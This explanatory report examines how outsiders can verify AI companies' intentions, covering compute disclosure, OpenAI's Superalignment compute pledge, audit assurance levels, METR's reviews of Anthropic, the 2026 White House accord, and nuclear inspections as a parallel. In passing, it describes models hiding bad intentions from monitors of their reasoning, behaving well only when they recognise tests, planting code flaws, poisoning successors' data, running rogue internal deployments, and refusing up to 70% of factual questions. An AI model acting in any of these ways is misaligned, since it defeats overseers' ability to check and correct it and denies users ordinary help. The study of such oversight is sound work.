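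AI companies used to routinely publish details of their models and training. OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail, and in 2022 Google published research on how compute, data and model design affect performance. That changed in March 2023, when OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons.

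The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit reports and several stated their training compute for the first time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average had fallen to 40. Seven companies submitted reports for that edition, down from fourteen.

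The fall is partly due to a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies also withheld information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations for training, but withheld the equivalent figure a year later.

Nine of the indicators concern compute. They cover the final training run, the total including experiments, the hardware, the energy used and how compute is divided among teams.

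| Compute indicators met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | IBM, Writer |
| 44% | DeepSeek |
| 22% | AI21 Labs, Meta |
| 11% | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
| 0% | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

The four companies that scored 11% met only one indicator, naming who provides their compute. Wan and colleagues note that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the least open developers.

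Outsiders can estimate some of what companies don't disclose. Meta publishes chip-hours and chip types for each release of its Llama models, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), which are enough for a fair estimate of operations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their largest systems, but that analysts can still estimate training compute independently. Such estimates can be very loose. Denain and Wu's estimate of the cost of training one video model by the Chinese company MiniMax ranges from $5 million to $51 million.

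### What share filings added in 2026

A company that sells shares to the public must tell investors about its main costs, and compute is usually an AI developer's largest. MiniMax and its Chinese competitor Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu used their filings to compare them with OpenAI. Final training runs accounted for about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million of research compute and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million.

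Anthropic made its American filing public on October 26. It shows $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini puts compute costs for the second quarter alone at $5.6 billion, and future spending commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Forlini separately lists $125.2 billion in data center rent and up to $120.5 billion in contracts with SpaceX, and adding those would account for most of the difference.

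These totals are in dollars, which give only a rough idea of the number of operations. Denain and Wu assume that training uses chips at 15% to 35% of their top speed and that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3.00. The same spending could buy nearly five times as many operations under the most favorable of these assumptions as under the least favorable. The totals also don't separate safety research from capability research.

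Securities law requires this disclosure, so it is hardly a signal of benign intent. An AI company with hidden aims would also have to report its compute costs if it wanted to raise money. But the figures are more believable than figures in a press release, because investors can sue over material misstatements.

Filings can also reveal information about a company's business partners. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that SpaceX's filing revealed a contract to supply Anthropic with compute, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, months before Anthropic published its own filing. OpenAI has not yet sold shares publicly, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that its audited accounts for 2025 became public through a journalist, and that close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft.

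### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The pledge could work as a tied-hands signal only if someone could tell whether OpenAI had kept it.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra chips in between, but these sources said management routinely refused this team's requests. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond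 to Kahn's request for comment.

The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had settled how to calculate the share. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year at first and nearly all of it in the fourth. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the compute secured by July 2023, it falls far short of an even schedule but fits the third one, under which OpenAI would have had until 2027 to provide the rest. Even after disbanding the team, OpenAI could have counted other safety work toward the total, and outsiders had no way to check.

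The shortfall doesn't prove the pledge was insincere when OpenAI made it. Most of Kahn's sources said the problems grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman that November, which Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had supported. One said they had existed from the start. Either way, outsiders could not have known from the announcement alone whether OpenAI meant it. A company that never intended to hand over the chips could have published the same sentence, expecting only its own staff to notice the shortfall.

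Staff also had reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back the equity of former employees who criticized it. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

### Records that would have settled it

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had already proposed a better method. It asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that outsiders can test against evidence. It also recommended that at least one lab measure the compute behind a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same. Brundage and several of his co-authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

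Ordinary business records would probably have been enough to check the 20% pledge. Purchase orders and cloud contracts would have shown how much computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. The software that assigns chips to jobs normally logs which account used which chips and for how long. An auditor could have added up the team's hours, then checked the total for all teams against the cloud suppliers' invoices, which OpenAI did not write.

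The auditor would also have had to adjust for the speed of the chips. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and gives its safety team the 1,000 oldest, which run at half the speed of the others. The team has 10% of the chips but only about 5% of the computing power. A record of refused requests would also matter, since a team may use few chips only because it asks for few. The pledge needed a minimum for each year too, because without one the company could always call a shortfall a delay.

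The auditor could have confirmed the percentage while keeping OpenAI's total compute and other details confidential, although someone would still have had to judge which projects counted as safety work.

Measurements taken from the hardware would be harder to falsify than a company's own logs. Fist and colleagues describe chips that can securely report facts about the code they run, and power meters that might show what type of work a data center is doing. They say that none of this technology is mature and that barely 50 people worldwide work on it. A power meter would have added little here, because it could not distinguish a safety experiment from another experiment of the same size. Such measurements are more useful between states that don't trust each other's records.

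### Why silence should be bad news

Two 1981 papers, by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom respectively, imply that if a company could prove what share of its computing power goes to safety but chooses not to, outsiders should assume the share is as low as it could be. Unlike an applicant in Spence's model, the company has evidence that it can show or withhold but cannot fake.

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, devote 20%, 10% and 3% of their compute to safety. Outsiders know the three percentages but not which company has which, and they trust a company more when they believe its share is higher.

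1. If all three stay silent, outsiders can only assume the average, 11%. A would rather be known for its 20%, so it publishes.
2. Silence now means B or C, whose average is 6.5%. B publishes its 10%.
3. Only C is left. Outsiders infer 3% whether it publishes or not.

Economists call this *unraveling*. If it worked in practice, outsiders would need no disclosure laws and could assume the worst of every silent company. But few would conclude from the Transparency Index that Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral and OpenAI all have equally bad secrets about compute, and there are reasons within the theory not to.

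### Why companies stay silent anyway

Disclosure may hurt the company that makes it, as Robert Verrecchia argued in 1983. Suppose publishing hurts each company as much as a drop of 4 percentage points in the share of computing power that outsiders think it uses for safety. A still publishes, because 20 − 4 = 16 is more than outsiders could assume if it stayed silent. B would end up with 10 − 4 = 6, so it stays silent if outsiders assume a share of 6.5 percent for silent companies. Outsiders then underestimate B's share and overestimate C's.

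The outcome also depends on what outsiders expect. If they expect a company like B to publish, they assume a silent company is at C's 3%, so B does better to publish its 6%. Both outcomes are stable. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu's *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that such models often have several stable outcomes, and favors the one in which silence looks best. The change after GPT-4 may have been partly a move from one outcome to the other, because once the leading developers stopped publishing, silence no longer made any of them stand out.

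Bertomeu and colleagues also show that unraveling can still happen despite a cost if the worst cases are bad enough. If C spent nothing on safety, B would get at most 5 by staying silent, so it would publish despite the cost.

Disclosing compute use harms some companies more than others, and outsiders can't see how much. IBM, which met every compute indicator, told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million in total. A developer spending billions has more to protect, so its silence about a training run is weak evidence of hidden aims. Competition is a much weaker reason to withhold the percentage of compute used for safety, because that figure gives a rival almost nothing to copy.

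A silent company may also lack the information. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company with bad news can then hide among those that have none to report. Suppose A and B each have a 50% chance of not knowing their own share. They publish if they know it, and C always stays silent. The expected share of a silent company is then

(0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 + 3) / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 9,

so C passes for 9% instead of 3%. This happens with real compute data, because a developer that rents chips may depend on its cloud supplier for energy figures. Wan and colleagues therefore give credit to a company that says it lacks a figure and names whoever holds it, which takes away some of the cover for those that do know. OpenAI could hardly have used this excuse for its pledge, since it budgeted compute by team every quarter.

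Unraveling also requires skeptical observers. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was closer to the truth. In theory, every sender with at least a 2 should report it, so receivers should take silence to mean 1. But senders often withheld low numbers, and receivers guessed too high on average when they did. If receivers guess 2.5 after silence, a sender with a 2 earns more by saying nothing. Receivers became more suspicious when they were repeatedly told the true numbers, but outsiders seldom get such feedback about AI companies.

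People also make imperfect use of what companies do disclose. In the experiment in *When Life Gives You AI*, participants worked through three kinds of task over ten rounds and could delegate each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. The researchers varied how many systems were poor and what participants could see about their quality. Some participants saw nothing, and others saw each system's accuracy. Another group, which faced the highest share of poor systems, saw both accuracy and a score for the quality of each system's data.

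Showing participants only the systems' accuracy helped them avoid poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems, but it helped less when most systems were poor. Participants who saw both scores avoided the poor systems but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, so they earned around 20% less than they would have by delegating fully. The researchers decided what to reveal, so the experiment tests how people interpret disclosures, not whether sellers would make them. For compute, it suggests that one clear figure, such as the audited share of compute spent on safety, could be useful even if a company didn't disclose the rest.

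## Outside auditors inside AI companies

An *external audit* is an independent check of a company's claims and practices that uses non-public information, such as logs of chip use, which can reveal a model the company never mentioned. Government testers who receive a model can find out how it behaves, while auditors can also ask what other models the company runs, who approved their release and whether staff followed the company's own rules.

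*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a detailed scheme for such audits. Auditors would check specific claims, such as a figure for training compute, and judge the company's practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and how the company divides it among projects, and how the company makes safety decisions. Findings in each area would help auditors check the others. For example, a company that cannot account for its chips may not know what its staff are doing, or it may be trying to mislead the auditors.

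### Four levels of assurance

An *assurance level* indicates how much confidence an audit supports and which errors or deceptions it could have missed. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level gives auditors all the access of the level below it, plus more. The cost estimates for the levels are very rough.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
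| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' inner workings; compute records; samples of training logs; records of safety decisions; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive attacks; checking that the audited model is the one in use | $1 million or more |
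| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full; training data; internal safety communications; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them; searching compute accounts for undisclosed training | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; buildings and staff at short notice | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several separate audit teams; bounties for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year |

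At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between a policy and the paperwork. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can also catch sloppy work and selective reporting of favorable test results. But they still assume that the parts they sample are typical and that the company is not deceiving them. Auditors at either level are unlikely to expose a secret training run or a careful fraud.

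At the two higher levels, auditors treat deception as a real possibility. AAL-3 auditors should catch most concealment, although a company that had compromised their monitoring equipment could still fool them. AAL-4 is designed for a well-funded opponent that fully intends to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took its standard of proof from arms control and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's AI safety measures.

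When the paper came out in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. The authors expected AAL-2 by the middle of the year and thought the higher levels might be possible in 2027, given enough investment. So the audits companies can buy today have a low probability, p, of detecting deliberate deception. A clean report is better evidence of competence than of honesty, and a company with hidden aims could agree to such an audit with little fear of being caught.

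### True findings that mislead

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways that auditors can be right about everything they examined and still give outsiders the wrong idea of the company.

Auditors may see only the best-behaved system. A large developer runs research models, previews for partners, versions customized for individual customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Auditors may correctly find that the public chatbot refuses to help with hacking while the company's engineers use a version that doesn't refuse.

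A system can also change after the audit even if its underlying model stays the same. The company may relax a filter, give the model a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model. Any of these changes makes the audit's finding out of date without anyone having lied.

A system can be unsafe even if each part seems safe when tested alone. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request but answer harmless-looking pieces of it in separate conversations, and a user or another program can then combine the answers. Testing a model alone can also make the whole system look more dangerous than it is, because strong monitoring can keep a worrying model under control.

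An AI company's public product may be secure while its internal systems are not. Logins and usage limits protect a chatbot from its users, but they don't stop a thief from copying the model's weights, the numbers that define it, from a poorly defended research server and running the model elsewhere. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

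All four problems can occur at an honest company, so a dishonest one can create them deliberately without giving itself away. It can offer only its flagship product for audit, or time the audit to end before a planned change, and every statement in the auditors' report will still be true. To prevent the first, auditors need a full list of the company's models, a way to check that list against compute records, and the right to choose which models they audit. To prevent the second, they can state which version and settings their conclusion covers and that it lapses when those change.

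### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best-documented early audit concerned sabotage by AI models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low, but not negligible. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting flaws in code or poisoning the data used to train its successors. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents.

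According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team had access from August 20 to the full report, the version with Anthropic's proposed redactions and a draft of the internal review. The team also saw sample data from Anthropic's tests of the models' behavior and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. Anthropic answered it, but METR could not publish the answers.

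One of those answers turned out to be wrong. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to keep its bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's question led to the correction, but METR depended on Anthropic's staff to investigate and report the result, so a company determined to hide the problem could have repeated its first answer.

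METR tried to rely less on Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them and others privately. By publication, METR had completed one interview, which turned up no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had grown between models.

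Anthropic redacted details of its data filtering, its model training, the differences between its model generations and the progress of its internal research. METR found these redactions justified and confirmed that Anthropic had marked them accurately in the public version. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a description of some missing evidence about the models' abilities.

METR agreed that the risk was low but thought parts of the argument were overconfident. It noted that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal without writing about it, or might recognize a test without saying so and behave well only for that reason. Anthropic also had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones because Anthropic had addressed many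 of METR's points by then. A nondisclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to check METR's text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes.

Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work at METR, count this among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic's staff spent time on it, and the company received some public criticism as a result. The audit provides little evidence about Anthropic's intentions, though, because the suspected saboteur was the model. METR could partly check whether the company's statements about risk were complete and accurate, which is one part of benign intent.

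### Rivals, pilots and embedded evaluators

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

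A competitor has the skill to find faults and a motive to publicize them, so under this kind of scrutiny both the chance of detection (p) and the loss from exposure (L) could be high. But each company knew the other was also writing about it, which gave both a reason to be polite. Neither saw the other's internal records or unreleased models, so these were mutual tests rather than audits.

METR's second sabotage review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covers Claude Opus 4.6 and is more critical than the first. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it had two major objections. Anthropic had not analyzed in depth whether the model behaved well because it recognized the tests, and its main evidence that the model's abilities were limited was a survey of 16 employees. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used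 the model for weeks without a major incident. Some of the reassurance therefore came from evidence that isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

Anthropic had a general right to veto that review. A veto usually makes published reviews less informative, because outsiders don't see the ones a company blocked. But METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. In May, METR (2026) published a harsher verdict on another Anthropic report, about AI that automates research, saying that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

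*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, also by METR (2026), extended the approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and private information on how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make it hard to shut down.

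No company had the right to approve that report. But any participant could leave without METR telling anyone, until it cleared its own private information for publication. If METR found that a company had hidden aims, the company could therefore leave quietly, so staying to the end is some evidence of good intent, much as a clean report is. Joining is not evidence of good intent, because a company that can leave quietly has almost nothing to lose by taking part.

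Some outsiders have also examined the companies' internal defenses, which tests of public products miss. METR's *Updates* page lists two three-week exercises. In the first, published in March, a METR employee attacked some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the second, published in October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

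Anthropic went further on October 15, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that Anthropic gave the team's six members company hardware and a place to work, and cannot veto their risk analysis. This arrangement comes closer to AAL-2 in the access it gives.

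Two reviews from that autumn show that deeper access does not guarantee fuller publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms and saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and describe in general terms what was missing.

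The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because a company has little to redact when it shows reviewers little. Using its deeper access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers largely cannot check METR's reasons for thinking so.

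### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though December reports name SpaceX in place of xAI. The one-page document followed a series of alarming safety failures. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

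Each company committed to having an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, an external auditor, technical safety controls and an independent board committee to review compliance. The accord included no dates, but on December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026) set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

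| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the accord remains nonbinding, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published deadlines also don't specify what the auditors may see, which systems they will cover or whether anyone outside will read their findings.

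A company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring a firm on December 30 to spend three weeks examining one chatbot and report privately to management. An AAL-1 audit costs at most an estimated $600,000, less than 0.01% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so the fee won't deter anyone. But refusing to sign might have hurt a company, since the president had invited the companies to sign on camera.

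The missing terms may also affect what honest companies do. Suppose a deep audit costs a company 4 and has a 0.4 chance of finding a hidden aim, while a shallow one costs 1 and has a 0.05 chance. A company whose hidden aim is found loses another 30. If outsiders can see which audit a company bought, they might give it trust worth 10 for the deep one and 4 for the shallow one. A benign company then gains 6 from the deep audit and 3 from the shallow one, so it buys the deep one. A company with hidden aims expects to lose 6 from the deep audit and gain 1.5 from the shallow one, so it buys the shallow one. Outsiders can then tell the two companies apart by which audit each bought.

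Now suppose outsiders learn only that each company has hired an auditor, and that this earns trust worth 7 whatever the audit's depth. The benign company nets 3 from the deep audit and 6 from the shallow one, so it too buys the shallow one. Publishing each audit's assurance level and contract terms would restore the reason to pay for a deeper one. All six companies have an auditor, so until they publish these details, having one will not distinguish them.

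### Who pays and who chooses

Accountants have faced the same problem for much longer, and under far clearer rules. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. An auditor in that position risks losing both fees by asking hard questions. Enron collapsed in 2001, after hiding debts that Andersen had failed to expose.

The German payments company Wirecard is an even closer parallel, because it asked for extra scrutiny. Journalists had accused it of inventing business, and in October 2019 it hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit in addition to its regular one. Refusing further scrutiny would have looked like a confession, so a company with something to hide had a strong reason to accept it. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the disputed revenue, partly because it had not received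 the documents it needed. Days earlier, Wirecard had told investors that the audit had found no evidence of manipulated accounts. In June it admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The special audit had given Wirecard more time, but KPMG's published list of what it could not confirm also helped end the fraud.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should not depend on a few large clients. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Specialist AI auditors would struggle to keep each client below that threshold because there are so few frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would also ban lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, make auditors disclose their financial ties and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and the AI industry.

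METR avoids part of the problem because it relies on donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from the staff of frontier developers. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, and it needs them to give it access. In its four-company report, METR said that the need for good working relationships had influenced its decisions, including the silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

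Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Some ties of this kind would require an accountant to step aside. Gyges's point about authority is hard to dispute, but the suspicion that METR goes easy on Anthropic fits less well with its record, since it publicly criticized the company's reasoning in May and again in November. Still, METR would be a stronger deterrent if Anthropic could not dismiss it.

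Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. One evaluator it has named is the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to business customers. Accenture's position is closer than METR's to Andersen's position at Enron. The accord sets no published standard for such ties and leaves each company to hire its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though Desai's firm sells AI assessments and might profit from stricter rules.

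### Reasons for limits, and ways around them

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict auditors. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It said its redactions in November protected information that could speed up other developers. An auditor that works for several rivals could also unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another.

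A company that shares secrets with outside auditors has to trust their security measures, because auditors are also targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality, and staff who work with unreleased models refer to them by codename.

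The first companies to accept audits must also spend engineers' time on them and face criticism in the press, while a competitor that refuses can make the same safety claims without doing either. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits of the AI they buy and that insurers could offer better terms to audited companies. More companies would then accept audits, but for reasons that have little to do with their intentions.

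A company with hidden aims would give the same reasons for keeping auditors out as an honest one. One way to tell them apart is to offer terms that meet the objection. Auditors can read sensitive records on the company's premises, using devices the company monitors, and a small part of the team can handle the most sensitive secrets and pass on only conclusions. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried software that lets the two sides run a test without revealing the model to the auditor or the questions to the company, though so far only on small systems. These arrangements reduce the harm a leak could do without making hidden aims harder to find, so a company that still refuses has to give another reason.

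It is harder to fix the problem of companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above, and they called for progress on ways to do this by the end of 2026. They also propose standard contracts, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and an oversight body like the one Congress created for accountants after Enron. The new body would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation.

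They also propose that if a company withholds evidence without a good reason, auditors should count that against it and say so. This needs no new institution. Financial auditors already qualify their opinion or decline to give one when a client won't produce the records they need, and investors can see when this happens.

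## Nuclear inspections in Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

In April 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told the UN Security Council that it could not verify how much plutonium North Korea had made. In those years the agency was also inspecting Iraq, which had just lost a war, and South Africa, which had secretly built and then dismantled six atomic bombs. Much of what the three governments were hiding later came out, so we can compare how each one treated inspectors with what it had to hide.

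States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons promise not to build any. They also declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Until 1991 inspectors mostly checked whether a declaration was *correct* (the declared material was where the state said it was) and seldom whether it was *complete* (the state had left nothing out).

Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors in Iraq could enter only four locations at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad with hundreds of buildings behind earth banks at least 30 meters high. Former inspectors recall in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations recorded by the American national laboratory PNNL, that every part of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program had begun at Tuwaitha. Iraq could admit inspectors year after year without revealing the program because the four locations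 were in order.

### North Korea's mismatched plutonium

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply it with power reactors. Its inspection agreement came into force on April 10, 1992, nearly five years late, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). On May 4, North Korea declared seven sites, including a small reactor at Yongbyon that had run since 1986, two much larger reactors under construction, and a "Radiochemical Laboratory", which was really an unfinished plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel.

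North Korean officials said the plant had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, far less than the several kilograms a bomb takes, from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation in the spring of 1990. They also invited the IAEA to visit any site in the country, declared or not, and let inspectors take samples of plutonium, waste and dust (Albright, 1994, *North Korean Plutonium Production*).

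The dust showed when the plant had operated. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the buildup starts again from zero. For every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, a sample contains about 5 atoms of americium after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. Swipes from inside the cabinets where workers had handled fresh plutonium pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

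The plutonium and the waste should also have contained the same proportion of plutonium-240, which builds up as fuel stays in a reactor, but the proportions differed. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, compared the plutonium and waste to "two gloves which don't match" in the IAEA (1993) briefing to the Security Council. The mismatch meant that there had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere.

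North Korea blamed the discrepancies on old waste from a 1975 experiment, which it said had mixed with the new waste. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this kind of explanation might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the cabinets.

None of this showed whether North Korea had hidden grams or kilograms of plutonium, because a ratio is the same for a large batch and a small one. The missing waste could have settled the question. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste. American satellite pictures showed two likely waste stores near the plant. Somebody had covered one with earth and planted trees there. The other was a building whose lower story was hidden behind banked-up soil.

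Two IAEA officials had already been inside that building in September 1992. They saw one story with some military equipment in it, and they had neither the pictures nor any instrument that would have led them to a basement. Access was of little use to inspectors until they had information from a source North Korea did not control.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 9, 1993 | The IAEA formally requests a special inspection of the two sites |
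| February 25 | Its board backs the request and allows a month for a response |
| March 12 | North Korea announces that it will leave the NPT |
| April 1 | The board finds North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement |
| June 11 | North Korea suspends its withdrawal, one day before it would take effect |

North Korea said the sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work. Blix offered to discuss arrangements that would protect genuine military secrets, but North Korea still refused. In May 1994 it unloaded the reactor so quickly, and in such disorder, that inspectors could no longer tell from the rods how much fuel it had removed earlier.

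An agreement with the United States that October froze the plants and put off inspection of the two sites for at least five years. *IAEA's Activities in North Korea*, a 1998 report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, noted that at facilities outside the freeze North Korea still refused environmental sampling, the method that had exposed it. The agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the NPT the next year and tested nuclear devices in 2006 and 2009.

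The tests removed any doubt that North Korea could build a bomb, but they didn't show how much plutonium it had concealed in 1992. Albright's article cited estimates of 6 to 13 kilograms. The nuclear scientist Hecker (2010), in *Lessons Learned from the North Korean Nuclear Crises*, estimated that the country produced roughly 2 to 10 kilograms before 1994.

Hecker gives diplomatic reasons why North Korea had let inspectors in. It had lost its Soviet-bloc aid and was exploring an accommodation with the United States, which was withdrawing its nuclear weapons from South Korea. The North Koreans also seem to have underestimated the inspectors. The IAEA had only just gained access to satellite images and the new sampling methods, largely because of Iraq. "They didn't know how powerful it was", one former official says in the PNNL conversations.

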